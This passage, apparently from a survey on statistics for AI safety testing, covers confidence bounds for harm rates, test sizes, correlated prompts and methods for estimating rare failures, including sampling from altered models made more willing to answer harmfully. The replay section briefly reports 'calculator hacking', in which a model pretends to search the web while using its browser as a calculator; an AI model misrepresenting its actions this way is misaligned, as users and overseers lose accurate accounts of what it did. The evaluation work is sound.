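Abraham attributes the betting interval's slight shortfall to approximations in the calculation. The Student's t interval, the usual small-sample version of the normal interval, is only a little narrower than Gaffke's and fails badly for some distributions. Abraham's software replaces the random weights with an exact calculation that takes less than a millisecond for any sample size.

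Further improvements to Gaffke's bound are likely to be small. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that no valid bound that ranks samples the same way can beat it. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the test behind the bound can be improved for some unusual samples, but does not provide a tighter interval that is generally useful. It also proves that in large samples Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the one based on the normal approximation.

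### Tests that may stop early

Like Catoni's interval, Gaffke's bound and the others above assume a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the highest acceptable rate of severe failures is 0.125%, the true rate is exactly that, and the tester stops once the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is no higher than 0.125%. This can happen after about 2,400 outputs with no severe failures, 3,800 with one, or 5,000 with two. Each check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the model, but the chance that at least one of the three passes it is about 9%.

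Betting methods, which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed for scores with a known range, avoid this problem. To test whether mean harm could be m, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that scores will be lower than m. Each output multiplies the money by

1 − λ(X − m)

where λ is the stake, between 0 and 1/(B − m). If the true mean is m, every bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it does reach 20, the tester rules out m and everything above it. The upper bound is the smallest m that the tester can rule out.

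Suppose the tester always bets half the largest allowed stake and m = 3.66. A severe failure halves the money, and a harmless output increases it by 0.18%. The 2,350 harmless outputs multiply it by about 75, the 48 mild failures multiply it by another 1.07, and the two severe failures divide it by 4. That leaves 20 units, so the bound is 3.66.

With the full stake, a test without severe failures would give a bound of 1.27 instead of 2.51, but a single severe failure would wipe out the money and make the bound useless. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which uses betting to audit dataset labels, therefore limits each stake to 90% of the amount that would lose all the money if the largest possible value occurred. The tester can change the stake during the test, but must choose each stake before seeing the score it applies to.

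For a test of fixed size, the tester can choose the best single stake afterwards, which lowers the bound to 3.22. Ming and colleagues cite a proof that the result is still valid. They also prove that Gaffke's test always gives evidence at least as strong as this version of betting, so Gaffke's bound is never higher. However, Gaffke's bound loses its guarantee if the tester stops early.

Betting also requires less independence than Gaffke's bound. It allows scores to depend on earlier ones, provided the expected score of the next output, given everything seen so far, is still μ. Testers who switch to more dangerous prompts after finding a failure break this condition, because they change the population they sample from.

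*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) applies betting methods to financial audits. Betting gives a confidence sequence, whose bounds all hold at once, so the auditor may keep the lowest bound so far even if a later error raises the current one. A safety tester may do the same, but should also publish the current bound so that readers can see when the latest outputs were worse than earlier ones.

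### Which bound to use

The table shows every bound for the 2,400 outputs with two severe failures, and for a test with the same 48 mild failures and no severe ones.

| Bound | Two severe failures | No severe failures | Proof for every sample size | Valid if stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 25.8 | 25.0 | Yes | No |
| Anderson | 25.8 | 25.0 | Yes | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | 6.04 | 3.62 | Yes | No |
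| Betting, half stake | 3.66 | 2.51 | Yes | Yes |
| Betting, best stake chosen afterwards | 3.22 | 1.27 | Yes | No |
| Binomial limits, severe plus mild | 2.66 | 1.29 | Yes | No |
| Stringer | 2.64 | 1.27 | Only for pass/fail scores | No |
| Gaffke | 2.64 | 1.27 | Yes, since 2026 | No |

Gaffke's bound is the best choice for a test of fixed size with independent outputs. The binomial version is nearly as good here, and a tester can calculate it in a spreadsheet. If the test may stop early, the tester should use a betting bound and accept that it will be somewhat higher.

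All these bounds are above the true mean harm of 1.02 even when the test finds no severe failures, whereas the normal interval then ends at 0.026. But with 2,400 outputs, none of them could show that a model meets a limit of 1. Gaffke's bound would be 1.25 even if every output were harmless, so a developer who wants to establish that limit needs a larger test.

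## How many outputs a test needs

The test needs more than 2,400 outputs, and how many more depends mainly on how rare severe failures are, even with a better estimator.

### A limit on every estimator

Lugosi and Mendelson prove a limit on the accuracy of any estimator of the mean, which Devroye and colleagues had established earlier. The proof compares two distributions. Both give a score of 0 with probability 1 − p. Otherwise the first gives a large score c and the second gives −c, with

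p = log(2/δ) / (2n)

The two means are cp and −cp, and the variances are equal. A sample from either distribution is all zeros with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 2δ for the small values of δ that testers use. An estimator returns the same estimate for an all-zero sample whichever distribution produced it. The means are 2cp apart, so that estimate is off by cp or more for at least one of them.

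With 2,400 outputs, δ = 0.05 and the σ of the running example, p is about one in 1,300, c is about 1,140 and cp is 0.88. (The theorem's margin is 1.12, slightly more than this construction gives.) The hardest case for an estimator therefore closely resembles a safety benchmark with rare severe failures.

The argument also works for harm scores, which can't be negative. Suppose one model is harmless, with a mean score of 0, and another scores 1,000 on one output in a thousand and 0 on the rest, with a mean of 1. About 9% of tests of the second model contain only zeros, as does every test of the harmless model. If an estimator returns less than 0.5 for an all-zero test, it underestimates the second model's mean by more than 0.5 in those 9% of tests. If it returns 0.5 or more, it overestimates the harmless model's mean by at least 0.5 in every test.

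In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) use an *effective sample size* to describe the difficulty. It measures how much of the sample helps to estimate the variance. For 2,400 outputs from the running example, it is about 2.4, which is also the expected number of severe failures. At about 3,000 outputs it jumps to the full sample size, because a test then has only a 5% chance of missing every severe failure. Hammouda and colleagues prove that an interval can't adapt to this difference by itself, so one that is valid for the hard cases has to stay wide for the easy ones too.

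### What a clean test shows

For a clean test, meaning one with no severe failures, the Clopper–Pearson limit at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is close to −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. Beyer and colleagues found safety evaluations with as few as 40 prompts, and no failures in 40 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 7%.

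The chance of a clean result shows how easily a test can miss a problem:

| True failure rate | 520 outputs | 2,400 outputs | 10,000 outputs | 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 79% | 37% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that running all 520 with no failures limits the failure rate to 0.57%. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing such a run. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600.

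A plan should also give a good model a fair chance of passing. Suppose a model has the usual mild failures but only one severe failure in 10,000 outputs, so its mean harm is 0.12. If the plan allows no severe failures, Gaffke's bound drops below 1 after about 3,100 outputs, but the plan has a 27% chance of wrongly rejecting the model. Allowing one severe failure raises the number of outputs needed to about 4,900 and lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting the model to 9%. The developer has to choose between these plans before the test starts.

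Clean results are harder to interpret when an AI agent can try a task many times. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps, where the agent fails all ten test runs at each step. At 97.5% confidence, its success rate could still be as high as about 8.8% at every step. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass four steps in a row, and the test results support a 1% upper limit on its chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than in the tests, where it began each step from a starting point the testers had prepared.

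### How far a clean test should change a belief

Excluding high failure rates is one standard of evidence. Another is how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. Kaur compares a failure rate of p with half that rate, since safety reports often claim that a new model fails half as often. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and 520 prompts, this *likelihood ratio* is 0.77. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the higher one now has a probability of 44%. A clean test of 2,400 outputs would lower that to 23%. Cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes a clean test of about 4,600 prompts.

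One failure in the 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 1.54 and raises the probability to 61%, so at this rate a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test. Kaur finds that a clean test is the stronger evidence when p is above about 0.13%. Above 0.27%, a single failure favors the lower rate, as a clean test does. At p = 1%, for example, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is reassuring.

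How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or less. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean prompts for p = 1%, about 9,200 for 0.1% and about 92,000 for 0.01%. If a test is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

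Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur examined eight evaluation suites with 250 to 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. But if one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the eight suites have only a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance requires about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 in a two-sided one.

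These calculations assume approximately independent prompts and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge counts more outputs as failures, which raises the rate. Kaur also assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them on each suite, and at least two suites measure something other than harmful answers. A result with no failures also gives no evidence about prompts unlike those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. This mismatch matters less for a benchmark meant to represent attacks, which need not resemble ordinary use.

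The same formula applies to people or programs that adapt their attacks to the model's answers, but each whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If they succeed against 90% and 85%, a failed campaign cuts those odds by only a third. Testers therefore need to know both success rates, and they need a model known to be unsafe to measure the rate against unsafe models.

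### Estimating a rate to a chosen accuracy

To estimate how often severe failures happen, testers have to find some. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% margin of error no larger than a fraction r of the true rate, the test needs

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r²p)

In the running example, p is 0.001. For a margin of ±50%, r is 0.5 and n is about 15,000. The requirement is really about the number of severe failures, because np is close to 1.96²/r² for any small p. An accuracy of ±50% takes about 15 failures, ±20% takes 96, and ±10% takes 384:

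| Severe-failure rate | Outputs for ±50% | Outputs for ±20% | Outputs for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |
| 1 in a million | 15 million | 96 million | 380 million |

The formula uses the normal approximation, which is rough for 15 failures. An exact interval, computed the same way as the upper confidence bounds, would run from 44% below the observed rate to 65% above it. If severe failures occur once in a million outputs, few testers could generate even the number of outputs in the first column, so they need methods that make severe failures more common in the sample.

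For mean harm, σ²/μ² replaces (1 − p)/p in the formula. The running example again needs about 15,000 outputs for ±50%, because nearly all of its harm comes from failures with the same score. If half the severe failures scored 200 and the other half 1,800, the mean would be the same, but the test would need about 24,000 outputs.

Testers have to guess p before they can use the table, and if severe failures are rarer than they guessed, the test will be too small. They can avoid guessing by testing until they have found a fixed number of severe failures, such as 16. The test then takes about 16,000 outputs if the rate is one in 1,000 and 160,000 if it is one in 10,000, with similar relative accuracy. They still need to limit the number of outputs, since the test would never end for a model with no severe failures.

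### When outputs are not independent

Outputs from the same prompt or template tend to fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The usual correction when planning a test is the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of outputs in each group and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives another kind of effective sample size. If 2,400 outputs come from 96 templates with 25 prompts each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 706.

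That figure describes the variance of the average, and Kaur warns that using it in a formula for clean tests is only a rough approximation. A better method, the *beta-binomial* model, lets each template have its own failure rate. If the overall severe-failure rate is 0.1%, this model gives the test a 31% chance of finding no severe failures, compared with 9% for independent outputs and 49% if 706 is used as the sample size. Under the beta-binomial model, a clean test puts an upper limit of 0.25% on the severe-failure rate, twice the limit for independent outputs.

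Correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied a mathematics benchmark that creates many problems from each template by changing details. For the model tested, ρ was about 0.74. The average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. In the 10-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

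On a programming benchmark, by contrast, tasks from the same code repository had a typical ρ of about 0.04, so testers can't assume that a value from one benchmark applies to another. The problem also affects studies of how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of a question are not independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

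Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results or a pilot with at least 15 templates or other sources. That works for common outcomes such as right and wrong answers, but a pilot with no severe failures can't show whether they cluster. A cautious tester can instead count each template as one trial, which fails if any of its outputs is a severe failure. If none of the 96 templates fails, the severe-failure rate is at most 3.1% at 95% confidence, whatever ρ is. This bound assumes only that the templates are independent draws from the population of interest.

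### More prompts or more samples per prompt

For a fixed number of outputs, new prompts are at least as informative about the average as repeated answers to old ones. Miller separates the variance of an average score into two parts:

(variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / number of prompts

Here K is the number of answers per prompt. Increasing K reduces only the second part. In Miller's example with pass/fail scores and evenly spread difficulty, a second answer to every prompt reduces the total variance by a third, and even unlimited answers reduce it by only two thirds.

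Repetition can still be worthwhile if good prompts are expensive. If a prompt costs C to write and check, and each answer costs c to generate and judge, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from

K = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is now the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If a prompt costs 100 times as much as an answer, the best K is about 30 for ρ = 0.1 and about 6 for ρ = 0.74. If ρ is unknown, a moderate K is safer than thousands of answers to a few prompts.

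Measuring failures per prompt instead of per response also requires repeated sampling, and Angell and colleagues found that switching between these measures can change how models rank. A model's temperature controls the randomness of its answers. Setting it to zero would remove the variation between answers, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior under test. It would also hide most rare failures, because a prompt with a 0.1% chance of a severe answer would nearly always produce its usual harmless one.

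### Comparing two models

Suppose model A produces 2 severe failures in 2,400 outputs and model B produces 5. The observed rates are 0.08% and 0.21%, and a leaderboard would show B failing two and a half times as often. But if the two models had the same true rate, each of the seven failures would be equally likely to come from either. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 2, in either direction, is

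2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 2⁷ ≈ 45%

An exact 95% interval for the ratio of B's failure rate to A's runs from 0.4 to 26, so the result is compatible with B failing far more often than A or less than half as often. With seven failures in total, only a 7 to 0 split would be significant at the 5% level, and with five or fewer, no split would be.

Giving both models the same prompts may not show which is safer either. Suppose A's two failures were on prompts where B also failed. Those prompts don't distinguish the models, which leaves three prompts where only B failed. If the models were equally safe, all three of these failures would come from the same model 25% of the time, so the difference could still easily be chance.

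Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on an example that aims to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 is far too small for rare failures. A one-sided test needs about 37,000 independent outputs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the severe-failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. At those rates, testers would expect to find about 37 severe failures in one model and 18 or 19 in the other.

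## Measuring failures too rare to meet by chance

When severe failures occur once in a million outputs, estimating their rate to within 50% takes about 15 million outputs. Testers can use fewer if they make failures more common and correct for the change, work up to severe failures through milder ones, or extrapolate from the worst results they have. Each method relies on an assumption to make up for the missing outputs, and when that assumption is wrong, the estimate is usually too low.

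### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a source that fails more often than the tested model, then counts each output for more or less than one to correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives output x, and q(x) the probability that the other source gives it. The tester draws n outputs from the other source and computes

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] Xᵢ

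where Xᵢ is the harm score of output xᵢ. The ratio p/q is the output's *weight*. The estimate is unbiased if the other source can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

Suppose an altered version of the model in the running example makes every severe failure 200 times as likely, so that 20% of its outputs are severe failures instead of 0.1%. Each one then has a weight of 1/200, or 0.005. A sample of 500 outputs contains about 100 of them, and the estimated severe-failure rate is

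(100 × 0.005) / 500 = 0.001

The standard error is about 9% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 125,000 outputs for the same accuracy.

If q(x) were proportional to p(x) times the harm score, every weighted score would equal μ, so in theory one output could be enough. Testers can only approximate such a source, because building it exactly requires knowing μ.

Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the tested model that is more willing to give harmful answers. They sample answers from the copy and weight them by how likely the original was to give them. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 outputs. A direct sample of 500 would have a 5% chance of containing at least one such failure. The efficiency matters because failures this rare are widespread. Given enough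 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B answered most of the forbidden requests harmfully at least once.

Angell and colleagues' comparison with direct sampling is a good test of their estimates for failure rates around one in 1,000, but provides little evidence for rates below one in 10,000. They sampled 10,000 outputs per request, so a failure with a rate of one in 10,000 would appear only once on average. They also left out requests whose direct sample contained no failures.

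With estimates that take less computation, the researchers could also study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 neutral rewordings of each request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. Direct sampling could not confirm the lower rate, but it did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. The rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the same request in use.

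The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. It also makes some judge errors more damaging. In the example above, harmless outputs make up 99.9% of the tested model's outputs and 80% of the altered model's, so their average weight is about 1.25. One false flag then counts as much as 250 real severe failures. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about two of the 400 harmless outputs, raising the estimated rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. Testers should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

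### When the weights are heavy-tailed

The example assumed that the alteration makes all severe failures more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of severe failure, equally common before the alteration, and that it makes the first kind 400 times as common and the second one-fifth as common. Failures of the first kind then have a weight of 0.0025, and those of the second have a weight of 5.

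A sample of 500 outputs has a 95% chance of containing no failures of the second kind. The estimated rate is then about 0.05%, half the true value, and its standard error is misleadingly small. Nearly all other samples contain one such failure, which raises the estimate to about 1.05%, about ten times the true value. The estimator is still unbiased, but because of the weights, a few observations again decide the result.

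Robust estimators don't solve this problem either. Truncating all weights at 1 gives an average estimate of 0.06%, and median-of-means with 24 blocks almost always gives about 0.05%. Both methods make the estimate steadier by discounting the failures that the altered model rarely produces. Truncation at a level c lowers the average estimate by at most the rate at which the tested model produces severe failures with weights above c. If that rate is negligible, so is the bias from truncation, but measuring the rate is the same rare-event problem.

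It is better to prevent large weights by drawing some outputs from the tested model itself. If a fraction λ comes from the tested model, the combined source is (1 − λ)q + λp, and no weight can exceed 1/λ. At worst, the estimate is about as noisy as one from a direct test with λn outputs. In the example, λ = 0.5 reduces the largest weight from 5 to about 1.7.

Angell and colleagues also mix the two models, but separately for each token, the word or word fragment that a model generates at each step. The limits then multiply across tokens, so with an even mix the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰. Switching to the original model after the first few tokens keeps the weights much smaller, because only those first tokens affect them.

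Testers who know the maximum weight can compute Gaffke's bound. But with λ = 0.5 and 500 outputs, the upper bound on the severe-failure rate is at least 1.2%, compared with 0.6% for 500 directly sampled outputs without failures. Importance sampling can make an estimate much more accurate without lowering this bound, because the sample can't rule out failures that the altered model seldom produces.

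### Finding the prompts that cause failures

Testers can also change the prompts rather than the model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for maths problems built from templates, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. The researchers first draw all values equally often. After each of ten rounds, they shift the draws towards values that appeared in failures, and at the end they weight the results to correct for the shift.

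This works because failures cluster. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, but that test scored the majority answer from 16 attempts. When the majority came from only four attempts, the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Voting removes random errors and leaves those that a prompt causes consistently, but a safety test has to count both.

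The search also can't adapt until it finds a failure. If the first round contains none, the second round draws the same prompts as before. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this kind of search with a method that doesn't need to find a failure. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely output, using artificial prompts and small models with one to four layers. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times.

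Wu and Hilton's alternative method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method and importance sampling both beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But they point out that some failures may be practically impossible to find even when their probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by sampling adaptively among the activations of trained language models.

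### Approaching severe failures in steps

*Subset simulation* splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with F_m the severe failure itself. Then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1})

If each factor is about 10%, four of them give a probability of one in 10,000. The tester can estimate each factor from a moderate sample:

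1. draw 1,000 random prompts and score the responses
2. set a threshold that the worst 100 responses reach
3. make small random changes to those 100 prompts until there are 900 new ones, undoing any change that takes the response below the threshold
4. repeat with higher thresholds until the responses reach the severe level

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this method in a system called RareTrap, which needs only the model's responses. They measured two ways in which models waste computing power, by producing extremely long answers and by repeating themselves. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

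0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 responses, about 335 of which reached 20,000 tokens. A direct test of the same size would expect to find about one.

But these probabilities don't describe real use, because RareTrap builds its prompts from 40 tokens chosen at random with the help of a second language model. The choice of that second model can greatly change the result. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built with one model and 0.93% of prompts built with another. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a failure will happen in deployment. They checked the estimates against direct sampling in four cases, found that the two agreed, and claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover.

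The method works for harm only if the score rises gradually. In the running example, 97.9% of outputs score 0, so the threshold for the worst 10% is also 0 and the search makes no progress. A judge that gives finer ratings would solve this, provided that mildly harmful responses lead towards severe ones. If a severe failure depends on an unusual phrase and nearby prompts get a normal refusal, the search will probably miss it.

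When the score and prompts are suitable, subset simulation can estimate mean harm as well as a failure rate. Its thresholds divide the outputs into severity bands. The tester multiplies each band's probability by its average harm score and adds the results.

### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Extreme value theory offers a formula for scores beyond the highest observed ones. For many distributions, the amount y by which a score exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

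P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and ξ, the *tail index*, sets the shape. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, ξ = 0 gives the exponential curve exp(−y/β), and a negative ξ gives a tail with a finite maximum. Scores above the threshold exceed it by β/(1 − ξ) on average if ξ is below 1, and that average is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

Small errors in ξ can change a forecast by orders of magnitude. Suppose 1% of outputs score above 100, and β is 50. The probability of a score above 1,000 is about 1.5 in 10 billion if ξ = 0, but one in 10,000 if ξ = 0.5. A test of 2,400 outputs can barely distinguish these cases, because only 24 scores exceed 100 and the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√24, or between 0.2 and 0.3. Mean harm is less sensitive to ξ, since scores above 100 contribute 1.5 to it in the first case and 2.0 in the second.

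Jones and colleagues avoid estimating ξ by assuming a particular kind of tail. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, and convert it to

ψ = −log(−log p)

They assume that ψ has the same kind of upper tail as the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maxima. The logarithm of the share of requests above a given ψ then falls in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it to predict how risky the riskiest request in a larger set would be.

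For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. The forecast multiplies the exponent by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in requests. This gives a chance of about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

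When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their comparison of forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 requests, they reported that 72% were this close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the values of ψ. The average error in that comparison was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

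Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. They also assumed that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which would not hold if attackers learned what works.

### Five checks on a tail index

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index says anything about a model that the mean and the tail average don't. Four open models continued prompts from a public dataset, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed five checks that a pair of models has to pass before anyone compares their tail indices:

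1. their mean scores are practically equal
2. their tail averages over the worst 10% are practically equal
3. each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold
4. the generalized Pareto distribution fits those scores
5. the estimated index stays nearly the same when the threshold moves slightly

A difference then counts only if it is larger than 0.10 and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

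A pilot shows why the third check matters. Zhou compared a model with a copy whose inputs had random noise added, using 2,000 prompts for each. The distribution fitted well, and the tail indices were 0.69 and 0.97. The difference of 0.28 seemed large, but its standard error was about 0.26 because each model had only 100 scores above its threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold per model, or about 31,400 prompts when the threshold is set to capture the worst 5% of scores.

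The fourth check found a false heavy tail. The tail indices of the four models' toxicity scores came out between 0.91 and 1.21. An index of 1.21 implies an infinite average, which is impossible because the scores can't exceed 1. The indices were high because many scores were bunched just below that maximum. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the distribution fitted the worst 1% of scores for all four models, and the indices were between −0.18 and 0. These new indices describe the tail of the log-odds and don't show that the underlying harm is light-tailed. The logarithmic scale of Abhishek and colleagues also changes what the tail measures.

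The fifth check rejected a difference of 0.139 between two models because it appeared at only one of five thresholds. No pair passed all the tests, but only one pair had means and tail averages similar enough to compare, and its difference of 0.095 was just below the required 0.10. The study is good evidence that tail indices are easy to misread, but it only weakly supports the claim that models' tails have the same shape.

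Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on ten values, which would not meet Zhou's standard for sample size. They need less data because they assume the shape of the tail, but ten values are too few to check that assumption.

### Replaying real conversations

The methods above can give precise estimates even when the test prompts are unrealistic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test on realistic prompts. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how many replacements are bad. After release, it can compare the predicted rates with the actual ones.

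Over several releases in the GPT-5 series, the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a prediction of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly a factor of ten or more. GPT-5.4's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report a predicted rate of 1.7 in 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2, a factor of 21, in the full paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

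The method is most useful when behaviour changes. Among 13 types of harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly for 12, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But across all 20 types of bad behaviour tracked for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

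Replay doesn't make rare failures more common in the sample. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of bad behaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit needed ten examples, which put the limit for discovery at about one in 35,000 messages for a sample of 700,000.

Outside testers can replay public conversations instead. With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

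### Which results can feed a mean-harm estimate

A mean-harm estimate needs realistic prompts, the rate of severe failures on them and a harm score for each failure. The methods differ in how much of this they provide:

| Method | Main assumption | Use for mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The other source often produces every important kind of severe failure | Direct, if the prompts represent real use |
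| Subset simulation | Milder failures lead towards severe ones | Direct, if the prompts represent real use, which RareTrap's don't |
| Generalized Pareto fit | The tail keeps its shape beyond the observed scores | Possible with hundreds of scores above the threshold and ξ well below 1 |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | The ten riskiest requests reveal the trend, and future requests are similar | A rough range only |
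| Replay | Past conversations and simulated tools resemble future use | Direct for common failures, but not for the rarest ones |

A tenfold error in forecasting the severe-failure rate matters greatly. If a forecast puts that rate between 0.01% and 1% in the running example, the mean harm could be anywhere from 0.12 to about 10.

Testers can combine replay with importance sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations contain 90% of the severe failures in the running example, and testers can recognise that 1% in advance. If they draw 1,200 outputs from the risky conversations and 1,200 from the rest, they expect 108 severe failures in the first group. Weighting the two groups by their share of real use gives a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points for the severe-failure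 rate, compared with 0.065 for 2,400 ordinary outputs. Nearly all of that error comes from the other 99% of conversations, where the testers expect to find only 0.12 severe failures.

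## Reporting the result

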